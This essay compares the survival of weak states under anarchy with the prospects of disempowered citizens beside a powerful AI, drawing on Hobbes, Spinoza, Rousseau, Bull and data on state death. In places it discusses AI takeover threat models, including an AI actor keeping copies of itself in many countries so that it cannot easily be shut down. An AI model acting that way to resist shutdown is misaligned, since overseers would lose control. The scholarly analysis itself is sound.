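# From weak states to powerless citizens and AI systems: how far the comparison holds

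## The inference from weak states to weak persons

Luxembourg and Bhutan each have fewer than a million inhabitants. Luxembourg borders France and Germany, and Bhutan lies between India and China. Any of these four neighbours is strong enough to conquer the small country beside it, and no world government exists to stop them. Yet no neighbour has taken over either country since the Second World War, and many other small states are in much the same position.

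Scholars of international relations have long tried to explain why small states survive beside much stronger ones. The explanation also bears on what would happen to people living under a government, or beside machines, that they had no power to hurt. Some writers take comfort from the small states. If Luxembourg can live next to Germany without being able to defend itself, then perhaps ordinary people could live next to an overwhelmingly powerful AI system, and perhaps AI systems could live among powerful states. Whether that comfort is justified depends on why the small states have survived.

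### States, anarchy and survival

A state is an organisation that governs a territory and its people and that other states accept as independent. Anarchy, in international relations, is the absence of any authority above states. It does not mean disorder, since states under anarchy trade, sign treaties and sometimes keep the peace for generations. A weak state is one whose own forces could not stop a stronger state from conquering it.

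The survival of weak states looks most puzzling under realism, the school of thought that expects states under anarchy to look after themselves. The historian Bret Devereaux, in *Fireside Friday, June 27, 2025 (On the Limits of Realism)* (2025), traces realism's starting point to Thucydides' formula, "the strong do what they will, the weak suffer what they must". Realists add that all states will therefore seek as much strength as they can get. If both claims hold, a state with no prospect of strength should have disappeared long ago, unless strong states obstruct one another.

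"Survival" can mean three things, and much of the argument depends on keeping them apart. The lowest level is continued existence, meaning that the state is still on the map, the person is alive, or the AI system still runs or could run again. The middle level is self-rule. The highest is welfare no worse than before. A party can have one without the others. Under a treaty in force from 1949 until 2007, Bhutan agreed to follow India's guidance in its foreign relations, so it existed without full self-rule. A small country whose large neighbour closes the border to its goods may still govern itself but lose much of its income.

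The people whose prospects are in doubt are disempowered citizens, whose labour, taxes, vote and capacity to resist no longer matter to those who rule. Hardly anyone fits this description completely today. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to states' dependence on their citizens, which it argues is largely why states serve them. People make and enforce the laws, and they staff the security forces, where they can refuse an order. Even a totalitarian state needs people for these jobs. If AI systems took them over, the tie between what states do and what people need could weaken or even reverse. The paper's historical example is the rentier state, which lives on oil or other outside income and so can be more independent of its citizens. The precedent is partial, because an oil state still has to hire human soldiers.

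An AI actor is an AI system, or a group of them, that pursues goals under no state's command. In the comparison, it can be the weak party, facing states that control the territory where its computers stand and could cut the power, or the strong party, facing people or states that cannot switch it off. One could argue from the survival of weak states either that people could survive beside a powerful AI or that an AI system could survive among states, but evidence for one conclusion may be useless for the other.

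Power is extremely unequal when the weak party cannot impose a loss the strong party would notice. France is far stronger than Luxembourg, but their inequality is not extreme in this sense, because occupying Luxembourg would tie down French troops and wreck a financial centre that French firms use. A disempowered citizen facing a government with a fully automated police force would be much closer to that extreme.

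### Hobbes's argument from equality

All this draws on an older argument about people with no government over them. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), based it on the premise that nobody is strong enough to be safe.

Chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, opens with the premise that people are roughly equal. Hobbes grants that they differ in strength, but "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by stealth or by joining with others who face the same danger. He thinks minds are more equal still, if one leaves out science, which few people have. He reasons that prudence is only experience, and that everyone gains the same amount of it in the same time. His further proof, which is close to a joke, is that nearly everybody is content with his own share of wisdom, and there is no better sign of an equal distribution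 than that.

Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want. When two of them want something they cannot both have, each can reasonably think he might win it, so they become enemies. A man who plants a field has to expect that a group will come and take the crop, and perhaps his freedom or his life. The group then faces the same danger from the next one.

This leads to fear and distrust, which Hobbes calls diffidence. He argues that the most reasonable way for a person to protect himself is to strike first and keep mastering others "till he see no other power great enough to endanger him". Even someone content to live within modest bounds has to do the same, because some men enjoy conquest for its own sake and would in time overrun anyone who only defended himself. Hobbes concludes that there are three causes of quarrel: competition for gain, diffidence for safety and glory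 for reputation.

The outcome is a war of everyone against everyone. By war Hobbes means a lasting tendency to fight, even if the fighting is not constant. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days and not a shower or two. While the tendency lasts, nobody can count on keeping what he makes, so there is little point in farming, building or sending out ships.

Hobbes's way out is common government. He argues that it is rational for each person to give up his claim to everything, provided that others do the same, since a man who disarmed alone would make himself prey. But people cannot rely on promises alone. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words", Hobbes writes in chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*. So the people must agree with one another to hand their power to one man or one assembly strong enough to punish whoever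 breaks the agreement.

In this argument, rough equality helps to start the war, because it gives everyone both hope and fear, but it also gives everyone a reason to end it. No man, "how strong or wise soever he be", can expect to live out his natural time while the war goes on, so even the strongest man gains by accepting a government.

A party that nobody could harm, alone or in a group, would have nothing to fear, so it would have no need to strike first and would be no safer for making an agreement. Hobbes recognizes this in *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, while explaining God's right to rule. He argues that ordinary men set up a sovereign by consent because none of them could rule the rest by force, but that a man of "Power Irresistible" would have had no reason not to rule by that power. Hobbes pictures such a man defending the others as well as ruling them, but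 at his own discretion.

The argument in chapter 13 therefore does not cover a party that no one can harm. Such a party has no reason for diffidence, one of the three causes of quarrel, at least as long as it does not expect the weak to grow stronger or to build a rival. The other two causes, competition and glory, remain. The party might leave the weak alone because they are no danger to it, or it might take what they have because they cannot stop it, and chapter 13 does not settle which.

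David Hume took up the same case a century later as a question about morals. In a passage Zagorac quotes in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, Hume imagines rational creatures who live among people but are too weak ever to resist them or make them feel the creatures' resentment. He thinks people would owe these creatures gentle treatment out of humanity, but not justice in the proper sense. Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* that Hume refuses even to call such dealings society, because society supposes some degree of equality. He does not predict that the creatures would die, but he thinks their treatment depends on the kindness of the strong, so a reader's confidence in their future will depend on how much the reader trusts that kindness.

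*Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), a paper on AI agents that learn alongside one another, treats it as very plausible that Hobbesian equality holds among such agents, so something like a sovereign may help them cooperate. That is reasonable for agents of similar ability, but it is of little help when one agent is far more capable than the others. Dan Hendrycks considers that case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He proposes an AI "Leviathan", in which many AI agents pool their power for protection and order, and compares it to the way human groups band together to resist a would-be dominator. He concedes that it would be useless if one agent were more powerful than the rest combined. In Hobbes's terms, the weak could then no longer match the strongest by joining with others in the same danger, so rough equality would no longer hold.

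### The inference in reverse

Hobbes observed that kings face one another like gladiators, with weapons pointed and spies at work, but that this causes less misery than the war of individuals because kings keep their subjects at work within their borders. Later theorists often compared states to persons. Reasoning from persons, with or without a government, to states without a world government is called the domestic analogy, and Hedley Bull, among others, thought it misleading. Anyone who relies on it should expect weak states to fare badly. Hobbes himself wrote that kingdoms try as hard as they can to subdue or weaken their neighbours. In his view, a group is secure only when it is large enough, compared with the enemy it fears, that the enemy does not see an obvious victory, and Luxembourg is far too small to meet that standard.

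The reverse inference begins with the fact that Luxembourg is there all the same, and reasons from the survival of weak states to the survival of weak persons or AI systems:

1. Weak states live beside much stronger ones, with no government over them.
2. They mostly survive.
3. So survival does not need equal vulnerability.
4. Persons and AI systems are like weak states in the respects that matter.
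5. So they too could survive beside a far stronger party.

The conclusion is only that weak persons *could* survive. Some people make stronger claims. Matthew Barnett, for example, expects AI systems to find that they gain more from trade and law than from conquest, even against weak opponents.

Premise 1 is the least disputed, though some scholars, including David Lake, hold that strong states have real authority over weak ones. If they are right, some small states survive under a partial government, so they are poor evidence about life without one. The step to 3 is sound, because a single state that survives beside a neighbour it could not seriously hurt is enough to show that equal vulnerability is not strictly necessary. But such a case does not show what protects the weaker state instead.

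Premise 4 hides that gap in the phrase "the respects that matter", which means whatever features allow weak states to survive. Nobody can judge the premise without first knowing what those features are. The argument's terms can also easily change meaning between the premises and the conclusion. The evidence about states mostly shows that they continue to exist, while people who draw comfort from it usually hope for self-rule and a decent life as well. And the power gap between Luxembourg and France is large but not extreme, whereas the fears about AI concern an extreme one.

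The following sections test premises 2 and 4. If either fails, the hopeful reading loses this support, but that does not establish the pessimistic reading. A strong party might spare weak people for reasons unrelated to states, such as the humanity Hume appeals to.

### The transfer test

Weak states may owe their survival to several things at once, and some of these may carry over to persons or AI systems while others do not. It makes sense, then, to take the mechanisms one at a time and to ask four questions of each:

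1. Which feature of the state produces the protection?
2. Does the person or AI system have that feature?
3. If not, does a substitute do the same work?
4. Does the protection last when the gap in power becomes extreme?

A mountain border is an easy test case. It protects a state because an invading army has to come through a few passes, where a small force can hold up a large one, and has to carry all its supplies uphill. The protection comes from having a territory with a border that is hard to cross. Bhutan has such a border with China, but its land runs down to the plains on the Indian side, so the Himalayas cannot be what keeps India out.

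A citizen has no such advantage. He lives in the territory of the government he has reason to fear, and its police are already in his town. An AI actor's computers are also in some state's territory.

The mountain makes an attack slow and difficult, and a few substitutes do a little of this. A person can move somewhere remote or go into hiding. An AI actor could keep copies of itself on machines in many countries, so that anyone trying to shut it down would have to find them all. Both protect survival much better than they protect self-rule, because someone in hiding stays alive by giving up most of what he would otherwise choose to do.

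When inequality is extreme, the protection fails for weak states as well as weak persons. Mountain passes slow infantry more than aircraft, and a party with enough machines could take every pass with negligible losses. It could also search for a fugitive, or for hidden copies of a program, with little effort.

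## How states differ from persons

Hobbes was sure that states fare better than persons without a common government over them. Later writers agreed that states and persons differ, but disagreed about which is safer. Anyone who argues from Luxembourg's survival that a powerless citizen can survive too assumes that whatever protects Luxembourg would also protect the citizen, so these differences matter to the argument.

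### Where the misery falls

Hobbes compares kings to gladiators, but says their quarrels do less harm than a war of individuals "because they uphold thereby, the Industry of their Subjects". "Thereby" refers to the posture of war. Its forts, garrisons and guns also shelter the people behind them, who can plant a field and expect to harvest it. A lone person has to guard his field himself, and cannot plant it while he does.

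Hobbes is comparing how much people suffer. He does not claim that states are safe, and elsewhere in *Leviathan* he calls sovereignty "subject to violent death by foreign war". The protection he describes is for people whose ruler wants them to work. Forts would still protect a disempowered citizen from foreign armies, but not from his own ruler, whom he has reason to fear.

Immanuel Kant at first took the comparison further than Hobbes did. According to Pashakhanlou's *Kant's Writings on the State of Nature and Coercion* (2009), Kant originally held that states, like individuals, must submit to a common power that can enforce its laws. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he instead proposed a federation that states would be free to join. He had come to think that people without a state cannot live justly, so each may force the others to form one, but that an existing state has already established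 some justice within its borders, so other states may not force it into a union. This argument concerns what states have a right to do, and it does not protect a small state from a neighbour that ignores it.

### Sleep and sudden death

In *Political Treatise*, left unfinished at his death in 1677, Spinoza argues that two states stand to each other as two men do in the state of nature, except that a state can guard itself against being overpowered, while a man cannot because he has to sleep every day, is often ill or grieving, and eventually grows old (chapter 3, section 11). In chapter 2, he argues that it is futile for one person to try to protect himself from everyone else. Because he also holds that people have only as much natural right as they have power, he concludes that a lone person's right exists "more in opinion than in fact".

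A state avoids these weaknesses because some of its members can watch while others sleep, and recruits replace the old. But keeping watch is of little use unless somebody can stop an attack. Luxembourg could watch its border constantly and still be unable to hold it against France. At most, the watch would rule out a secret conquest and give other states time to react, and the protection would then come from them.

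In his next section, Spinoza counts a state as its own master only so far as it can look after itself. It is under another state's control so far as it fears that state's power, cannot do what it wants because of that state, or needs its help to survive or grow. By this test, Bhutan was partly under India's control while its old treaty was in force. The fact that a state can keep guards awake at all hours therefore helps explain why a strong state is safer than a strong man, but it does not explain why a weak state survives.

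Hedley Bull, the leading theorist of the English School of international relations, made vulnerability part of a general case against the domestic analogy. He took up the subject in *Society and Anarchy in International Relations* (1966) and returned to it in *The Anarchical Society* (1977).

Pashakhanlou finds three arguments against the analogy in Bull's later book. First, the modern system of states does not resemble Hobbes's state of nature, because armed forces provide some security and shared norms limit what governments do. Second, order can come from common interests and a sense of community as well as from a supreme power. Third, states differ in kind from persons, because they control territory and resources that they can use to create the conditions of a good life at home, and they are much harder to destroy.

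Bull's argument about the sources of order does not depend on any special feature of states. If common interests can keep the peace without a ruler, they could do so among persons as well, and this part of his case most supports the hopeful reading. But common interests keep the peace only when both parties stand to lose from a conflict. Two farmers who trade each season both lose if they fight, whereas a disempowered citizen has nothing that the strong party would miss.

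The argument about vulnerability compares states in general with persons, but Bull qualified it. In notes on Bull's work, Lee (2010) reports that Bull thought great powers far less vulnerable to attack than small states. The reverse inference, from states to persons, relies on small states, the ones Bull considered most vulnerable.

Nuclear weapons may also change the comparison. According to Lee, Bull thought the weakest state might be able to kill the strongest only once nuclear weapons had arrived. According to Pashakhanlou, Bull held that even in the nuclear age, it is far easier to kill one person than to eliminate a state. The two accounts are compatible, since a nuclear attack could destroy a country and still be much harder to carry out than a murder.

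Some scholars of Hobbes, including David Gauthier in *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969), discussed whether the spread of nuclear weapons could eventually make states equally vulnerable. If it did, the domestic analogy would become stronger, because states would face one another much as Hobbes's individuals do. But this would not strengthen the reverse inference, from states to persons. Citizens, like Luxembourg and Bhutan, have no nuclear weapons. A small state that has them can impose a terrible loss on the strongest state, so its survival does not show that the weak can survive without being able to hurt the strong.

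### How a state dies

A state can die while nearly all its people live, so its defeat differs from a person's death. Jaede (2015), in *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought*, finds this difference throughout Hobbes's work. Hobbes says that when an enemy wins a final victory and the state can no longer protect anyone, the commonwealth dissolves and everyone is free to protect himself as he thinks best. He may become the conqueror's subject if the conqueror accepts his submission. Jaede argues that this is possible because people made the state, so they can take it apart and put it together again under a new ruler. A conqueror who wants lasting rule needs some trust from the people he has beaten, which gives him a reason not to do them the greatest possible harm.

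Hobbes knew that conquerors do not always act on this reason. In *Behemoth*, his history of the English Civil War, he writes that Cromwell subdued Ireland with "horrid executions" and killed or exterminated a great part of its people.

In a fragment on the state of war, probably from the 1750s, Jean-Jacques Rousseau argues that war is a relation between states and never between private persons (in *The Political Writings of Jean Jacques Rousseau*, ed. C. E. Vaughan, 1915). He writes that an agreement among its people holds a state together, and that if someone could cut that agreement with a single blow, the state would die without anyone dying.

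A state can also return after it is destroyed, which a person cannot do. Poland vanished from the map in 1795 and returned in 1918. The same survival rate among the weak also means a different loss for states than for persons, because most people in a fallen state may live on under new rulers. An AI actor may be closer to a state than to a person if somebody keeps a copy that could run again.

A state's survival does not guarantee that its people survive either. Cambodia remained a state throughout the rule of the Khmer Rouge, whose government caused the deaths of well over a million Cambodians. A count of surviving states would include Cambodia as a success, but a citizen who faces an overwhelmingly strong government is much more like the Cambodian people than the Cambodian state.

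### Rousseau on growth without limit

Rousseau thought the more important difference favours persons. In the same fragment, he argues that nature limits a man's strength and size. His life is short, his stomach does not grow with his wealth, and his capacity for enjoyment stays the same however much his passions increase. Rousseau adds that a man can live without other people's help and that the earth produces more than enough to feed everyone, so nothing forces him into contact with others.

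A state has no natural limit on its size, because it is an artificial body. It feels weak as long as any other state is stronger. Its size is purely relative, so it can become weak without losing anything if a neighbour grows. Rousseau concludes that a state's safety requires it to become more powerful than all its neighbours. Nature limits inequality among men, he writes, but inequality among societies can keep growing until one absorbs all the others.

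Spinoza thought that a state's artificial body made it safer than a man. Rousseau thought nearly the reverse, that it made states more dangerous to one another. He even claimed that the feeblest man has, in proportion, more strength to preserve himself than the most robust state, because the parts of a man's body work together, whereas citizens each keep a life of their own. A state therefore loses much of its members' strength to friction, and a small accident can break it apart.

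Rousseau's claim about proportion concerns how well a thing holds together, not how well it would withstand a much stronger attacker. A sparrow may hold together better than an empire, but that would not protect it from one.

The same friction works against the growth that Rousseau fears. He holds that small states are more vigorous for their size than large ones, and that the common will weakens as territory spreads, until the state collapses under its own weight. States therefore have no fixed maximum size, but they tend to weaken as they grow. To absorb all the others, a state would have to conquer faster than it decays, and none has managed this so far.

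Machines could remove the limit that Rousseau thought nature had placed on persons. If one man commanded machines that fought, stood guard and produced what he needed, his strength would no longer depend on his body. The machines would keep watch while he slept or was ill, so most of the weaknesses on Spinoza's list would matter much less. The friction would shrink too, as long as they obeyed him, because they would have no separate lives that competed with his purposes. If they disobeyed and pursued goals of their own, they would be an AI actor, and Rousseau's bodily limits would not apply to it.

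Some of the limits would remain for the man. Arguing against Hobbes, Rousseau asks what a conqueror would gain by killing everyone else. He could not eat all the fruits of the earth, and no one would be left to gather the harvests of every climate for him or to admire his power. Rousseau concludes that such a man would instead put people in chains, so that he would at least have slaves. Machines could do the harvesting, which would remove that reason for keeping people alive. But the man could still eat only so much, and he might still want admirers.

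A person with powerful machines might not be moderate even if his wants were limited. Rousseau's states expand for safety, and he might do the same as long as anyone else had machines to match his. Inequality among persons could then grow as Rousseau expected it to grow among states, and the weak would have reason to fear that someone would absorb them too.

### How far Hobbes meant the comparison

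Reasoning from states to persons is older than reasoning from persons to states. Richard Tuck, a historian of political thought, suggests that early modern philosophers first noticed the anarchy among princes and then imagined that individuals must once have lived the same way. The legal scholar David Singh Grewal, in *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* (2016), applies this to Hobbes, who doubted that the war of everyone against everyone had ever been general, and whose surest example of it was the behaviour of kings. But Hobbes carried over the hostility of kings to persons, whereas the comparison of weak states with powerless citizens carries over the tolerable outcome of anarchy among states. Hobbes thought that outcome depended on having a country to shelter, which persons lack.

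Grewal argues that Hobbes meant his comparison of states to persons to describe the problem, the lack of a common power, and not the solution. Hobbes never proposes a world sovereign, although the idea was familiar from Roman emperors and medieval popes who had claimed to rule the whole earth. Many later readers added that proposal themselves. Bull thought Hobbes left it out because he saw states as less at risk than persons.

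Grewal accepts this and adds another reason. He thinks Hobbes saw a well-ordered commonwealth as the cure for both kinds of disorder. Its sovereign makes the citizens equal, which weakens the vanity that drives people to fight for glory. Such a state can also fortify its borders and spy on its neighbours, so it does not have to guess at their plans and strike first. Hobbes also warns that war is a poor way to get rich because, as in gambling, few people win. Grewal concedes that his reconstruction is speculative, since Hobbes never describes a world made up of such states.

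Jaede thinks Hobbes had a different reason for expecting long periods of peace, namely that rough equality has opposite effects on persons and states. Persons who can all kill one another become distrustful and attack first, whereas states with similar numbers of obedient subjects hold back because they can see that an attack would probably fail.

Jaede's evidence includes a line from a late dialogue by Hobbes, which says that nations will invade one another "upon every visible advantage". Grewal warns against relying on this line, because Hobbes gives it to a lawyer whose opinions the dialogue is meant to undermine. But Jaede does not need it, because Hobbes already makes a group's security depend on its size compared with the enemy it fears in *Leviathan*.

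Both readings describe peace between states of roughly equal power. Jaede's states deter one another because neither side has an obvious advantage, and Grewal expects peace among sovereigns who are at least "similarly situated". Neither reading explains why France doesn't attack Luxembourg, which is far weaker.

Grewal reports Glen Newey's suggestion that obvious differences in strength keep states from attacking out of fear, and he notes that Charles Beitz makes a similar argument in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). On this view, the domestic analogy fails because it depends on a rough equality that states lack.

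This argument and Jaede's need not conflict, because they concern different motives. A large gap in power makes the strong side less afraid, but it also makes conquest easier. Whether the weak are safer depends on whether the strong side was more likely to attack from fear or for gain. Both effects apply as much to persons as to states, so the comparison holds here for the danger as well as the safety.

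### Turning the differences around

Spinoza and Bull used differences between states and persons to show that the misery of persons without a government does not mean that states must be equally miserable. The same differences count against an inference in the other direction:

1. States can bear anarchy because they have some feature, such as a sheltered interior or a death that need not kill their people.
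2. Persons lack that feature.
3. So the fact that states can bear anarchy is no reason to expect that persons could.

Bull explains why the world needs no government by pointing to features of states that persons lack. Someone who relies on this explanation cannot also cite the good record of states as evidence about persons, unless they can point to something else that protects both states and persons.

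Even if weak states are protected by a feature that persons lack, something else might protect persons. The argument also depends on that feature actually protecting weak states, and some of the classical differences between states and persons do little to protect them. If sleepless guards do not keep Luxembourg alive, a citizen is no worse off than Luxembourg for having to sleep. But weak states have a sheltered interior as much as strong ones do, and they too can cease to exist without their people dying. These features could matter a good deal if a conqueror finds it hard to replace a working government or to rule people who remember having their own.

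The transfer test also covers substitutes, meaning ways persons can make up for their weakness. They can join together, post guards, divide the work and defend a piece of land. By then they have more or less founded a state, and the evidence about states begins to apply to them. This would be open to people in an unclaimed wilderness, but a disempowered citizen already lives under a government that controls the land and would not let him set up another.

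### What persons have in their favour

A private person may, however, be safer than a small state. States go to war over land and resources, and because they fear one another. A private person has no territory that others want and no army that they fear.

Several classical arguments support this reply. Rousseau's natural man seldom quarrels for long because he needs so little from others, and Rousseau holds that war is aimed at the state rather than at the people in it. Jaede collects passages in which Hobbes treats the sovereign as the main target. In one, Hobbes writes that the enemy usually aims at the head, and in another that a deposed ruler remains a threat to those who deposed him as long as he lives. Ordinary subjects are not dangerous in this way, and a conqueror can accept them one by one. A strong party may also find a single person too unimportant to attack.

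People who are harmless alone may be dangerous together, so a government that can fall to a revolt may still fear them. Spinoza observes that a state's power shrinks when it gives many people reasons to combine against it, and that a state, like a man, is less its own master the more it has to fear. The argument that harmless people give others no reason to attack out of fear works better for a party so strong that no combination could hurt it, although such a party could still attack for gain.

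Persons also take up land, even if none of them owns much. Hobbes advises a state with too many poor people to send them to thinly peopled countries, where they should not exterminate the inhabitants but "constrain them to inhabit closer together" and farm small plots instead of ranging over wide stretches of ground. These inhabitants threaten no one in the settlers' home country, but Hobbes would still have the settlers take most of their land because it is useful. In his version, the inhabitants keep their lives but lose much of their self-rule and possibly their welfare. Many of the peoples whom European settlers displaced also lost their lives.

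Luxembourg's territory gives other states a motive to attack it, but it also provides the country with an income, a police force and somewhere for its people to live. A person without territory gives others no such motive, but also lacks the means that territory provides. He is therefore safer than Luxembourg near a strong party that wants nothing he has, but worse off if that party wants the land he lives on.

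## How often weak states survive

Premise 2 of the reverse inference is that weak states mostly survive. The classical writers and most of their successors argued about the safety of states without counting how many had died. In *State Death in the International System* (2004), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal observed that scholars often assumed survival was a state's main goal, but that nobody had systematically examined how often states die or why.

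### One state every three years

Fazal defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Conquest is the most common cause, but a state can also die by agreeing to merge with another, as East Germany did in 1990. By this definition, Bhutan came close to state death under its old treaty with India.

Nearly half the states on a map of the world in 1816 no longer exist, according to Fazal's book *State Death* (2007). In a later essay, *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), she writes that a state disappeared every three years on average from 1816 to 1945, even though the world had only about a third as many states as it has now. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period. Usually, an enemy army sacked the capital and the enemy's government annexed the territory.

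If there were about sixty-five states, a third of today's number, and one died every three years, then roughly one state in two hundred died each year. At that rate, a state has an even chance of lasting about 135 years. The same risk would be alarming for a person. It equals 500 deaths a year per 100,000 people, compared with a world homicide rate of about six, and over eighty years it would kill about one person in three. Whether weak states "mostly survive" therefore depends on the period, because nearly all of them survive any given year but many do not last a human lifetime.

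Fazal finds that violent state death virtually ceased after 1945. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975. Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, but a coalition led by the United States drove it out. Fazal also counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, even though the United States claimed no territory in either country. These are a handful of cases in almost eighty years, during which the number of states grew to nearly two hundred.

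The political scientist Dan Altman found in a 2020 article that states kept trying to take small pieces of one another's territory after 1945, even as attempts to conquer whole countries became rare. A weak state could therefore expect to survive but might still lose some of its land.

Fazal attributes much of the change to a norm against conquest that the United States backed, and she warns that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences shifted. If she is right, the record since 1945 is weaker evidence than it looks that weakness is bearable. If small states all survive because of the same arrangement, a hundred of them are closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred, and all of them could lose their protection at the same time.

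### States caught between rivals

In her 2004 article, Fazal also examined which states die. She compared states year by year, controlling for power and alliances, and found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. A state's power was tenuously linked to its survival.

Either rival might leave the buffer state alone if it could be sure that the other would too. But neither can make a promise that the other can rely on, and whichever takes the buffer gains strength and a better position, so each has a reason to move first. This is an indirect form of what Hobbes called diffidence, because the strong states attack the weak one out of fear of each other. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795, and Japan annexed Korea after wars with China and Russia. Germany also occupied Luxembourg,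 a buffer between it and France, in 1914 and again in 1940, and annexed it in 1942.

*Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) tests whether buffer states die because of their position or because of land disputes that both make them buffers and lead to their deaths. It uses a wider set of cases, which includes groups that held territory without outside recognition. The chapter reports strong support for the buffer hypothesis and none for the rival explanation. It also finds that buffer states are more likely to lose wars, which partly explains why they die.

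The weak relationship between power and survival supports the hopeful reading, since it suggests that weakness alone does not doom a state. But the finding covers only the states on Fazal's list, which leaves out most of the weakest states of the nineteenth century. The buffer finding is harder to classify as hopeful or pessimistic, because people caught between two rival governments or AI systems could be in danger for the same reason as Poland, while people under a single government or AI system with no rival would not face that danger.

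### The states missing from the count

Fazal started from a list of the world's states kept by the Correlates of War project, a long-running collection of data on conflict, and later revised it. For the nineteenth century, the project counts a polity as a state mainly if both Britain and France kept a diplomat there ranked chargé d'affaires or higher. By this rule there were 23 states in 1820, all in Europe and the Americas, according to the *Asian Review of Books* review of *Before Colonization*, a 2025 book by Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths.

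Butcher and Griffiths had already criticised the rule in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816–2011* (2013), arguing that it excludes entire systems of states and that an inconsistent size requirement also removes many mid-sized states before 1920. The second version of their own register, described in *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2* (2020), contains 482 states between 1816 and 2016. To be included, a state needs a population of at least 10,000, autonomy over a specific population, and sovereignty that is either uncontested or acknowledged by the relevant outside powers.

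Butcher and Griffiths find about 219 states in 1820, more than nine times the older figure. Butcher (2025) writes in *Before Colonization*, a short introduction to the book, that there were more states in 1825 than there are today, and that South Asia, Southeast Asia and West Africa were dense with them. Most had disappeared by the start of the twentieth century. In *Colonization*, Griffiths (2025) writes that this "may be the largest state extinction event in history".

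The codebook gives start and end dates for the 120 entries that the second version added, all of which had ended by 1944. Benin fell to a British expedition in February 1897, and French troops took Sikasso, in what is now Mali, in May 1898. Badung, on Bali, ended in 1906, when much of its royal court walked into Dutch gunfire rather than submit. Other entries ended without conquest, including nine small German states with the end date of 18 August 1866, when they joined Prussia in the alliance that became the North German Confederation. Butcher and Griffiths code colonisation, annexation and voluntary unification as different kinds of ending.

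The 120 include no survivors because any small state that lasted until the League of Nations or the United Nations admitted it would eventually have entered the older list. A state that fell in 1897 had no later chance to be counted, so the older list was bound to omit mainly states that died.

The rule about diplomats adds a further distortion. It excludes states without diplomatic missions, which were less likely to survive, so it makes survival look more common than it was. Fazal found that African and Asian states with only commercial treaties with the imperial powers were more likely to die than Latin American and Middle Eastern states that hosted consulates and embassies. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and it later annexed all three.

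The wider register has problems too. Butcher explains that most of the states it adds ruled through vassals who kept considerable autonomy, so borders were fuzzy and sovereignty often overlapped. When a ruler already deferred to an overlord in some matters, it is hard to name the year he lost control. Gianyar, another Balinese kingdom, appears three times, with two gaps when it did not qualify as a state. Butcher and Griffiths removed Swat, in what is now northern Pakistan, from the second version because they no longer thought it met their criteria. But errors of this kind could hardly account for the gap between 23 and 219.

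Even a threshold of 10,000 inhabitants would exclude most of the Aboriginal societies that British settlers displaced in Australia.

The rate at which European states disappeared also depends on how many are counted at the start. In *Reflections on the History of European State-Making* (1975), the sociologist Charles Tilly estimated that Europe had some five hundred more or less independent political units in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), he thought one could plausibly count anywhere from eighty to five hundred at the end of the fifteenth century, depending on whether, for example, each Swiss canton was a unit. A fall from five hundred to twenty-five over four centuries is a loss of about 0.75 percent a year, and a fall from eighty is a loss of about 0.3 percent. Fazal's half a percent a year for 1816 to 1945 lies between the two.

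Tilly's figures show a net decline, so they leave out units that appeared and vanished between the two dates. Many of the others merged into larger states through marriage, inheritance, purchase or treaty rather than conquest. A change of ruler by marriage might alter little for the people of a small duchy, although it ended the duchy's self-rule just as conquest would have.

Unrecognised polities have probably become safer as well. The political scientist Douglas Lemke has collected data going back to 1810 on "territorial contenders", groups that control territory whether or not other states recognise them, such as Somaliland. In a short note on Lemke's book, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch reports that the norm of sovereignty after 1945 appears to lower death rates for these groups even more than for recognised states. Lemke counts a contender as dead even when it takes over the government, so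 his rates are not directly comparable with Fazal's.

A count of recognised states leaves out one recent exception, the republic that Armenians ran for some thirty years in Nagorno-Karabakh, a region inside Azerbaijan's borders. No member of the United Nations recognised it. In September 2023 Azerbaijan took the territory in an offensive that lasted about a day. More than 100,000 people, nearly the whole Armenian population, fled, and the republic formally ceased to exist at the start of 2024.

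### Existence without self-rule

The counts record whether a state continued to exist or, in Fazal's version, whether it kept control of its foreign policy. They do not measure welfare.

The Soviet Union occupied and annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940 and, apart from three years of German occupation, held them until 1991. They lost self-rule completely but kept a sort of legal existence, because the United States and a number of other governments never accepted the annexation, and Baltic diplomats kept legations open in Washington for half a century. Fazal notes that Franklin Roosevelt was willing to delay an alliance with the Soviets because they demanded recognition of their rule there. When the three countries regained independence, they claimed to be the same states that existed in 1940. This legal continuity did little for the people who lived there in the meantime. In March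 1949 alone, Soviet authorities deported about 90,000 people from the three countries, most of them women, children and old people.

Poland between 1939 and 1945 is a harsher case. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered it within weeks and divided it. Its government went into exile, eventually in London. The Allies recognised this government, and tens of thousands of Polish soldiers fought under its command. A scholar who judged survival by diplomatic recognition could say that the Polish state survived the war, even though about six million Polish citizens, roughly half of them Jews, died. Poland emerged from the war in 1945 with different borders and a government that Moscow controlled, and it did not recover self-rule for many more years.

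Fazal estimates that about half of the states that died violently since 1816 later came back, so conquest is often not final. A list of today's states therefore understates past conquest, because it includes states that were conquered and later restored, such as Poland and the Baltic states.

After 1945, strong states more often replaced a weak state's government than absorbed its territory. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 to keep it in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, and installed a friendlier regime. Hungary survived as a state and kept its territory, but it lost much of its self-rule, and about 200,000 of its people fled. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in 1978 and set up a puppet government. Cambodia also lost self-rule, but the invasion saved many of its citizens by driving out the Khmer Rouge and ending its mass killing.

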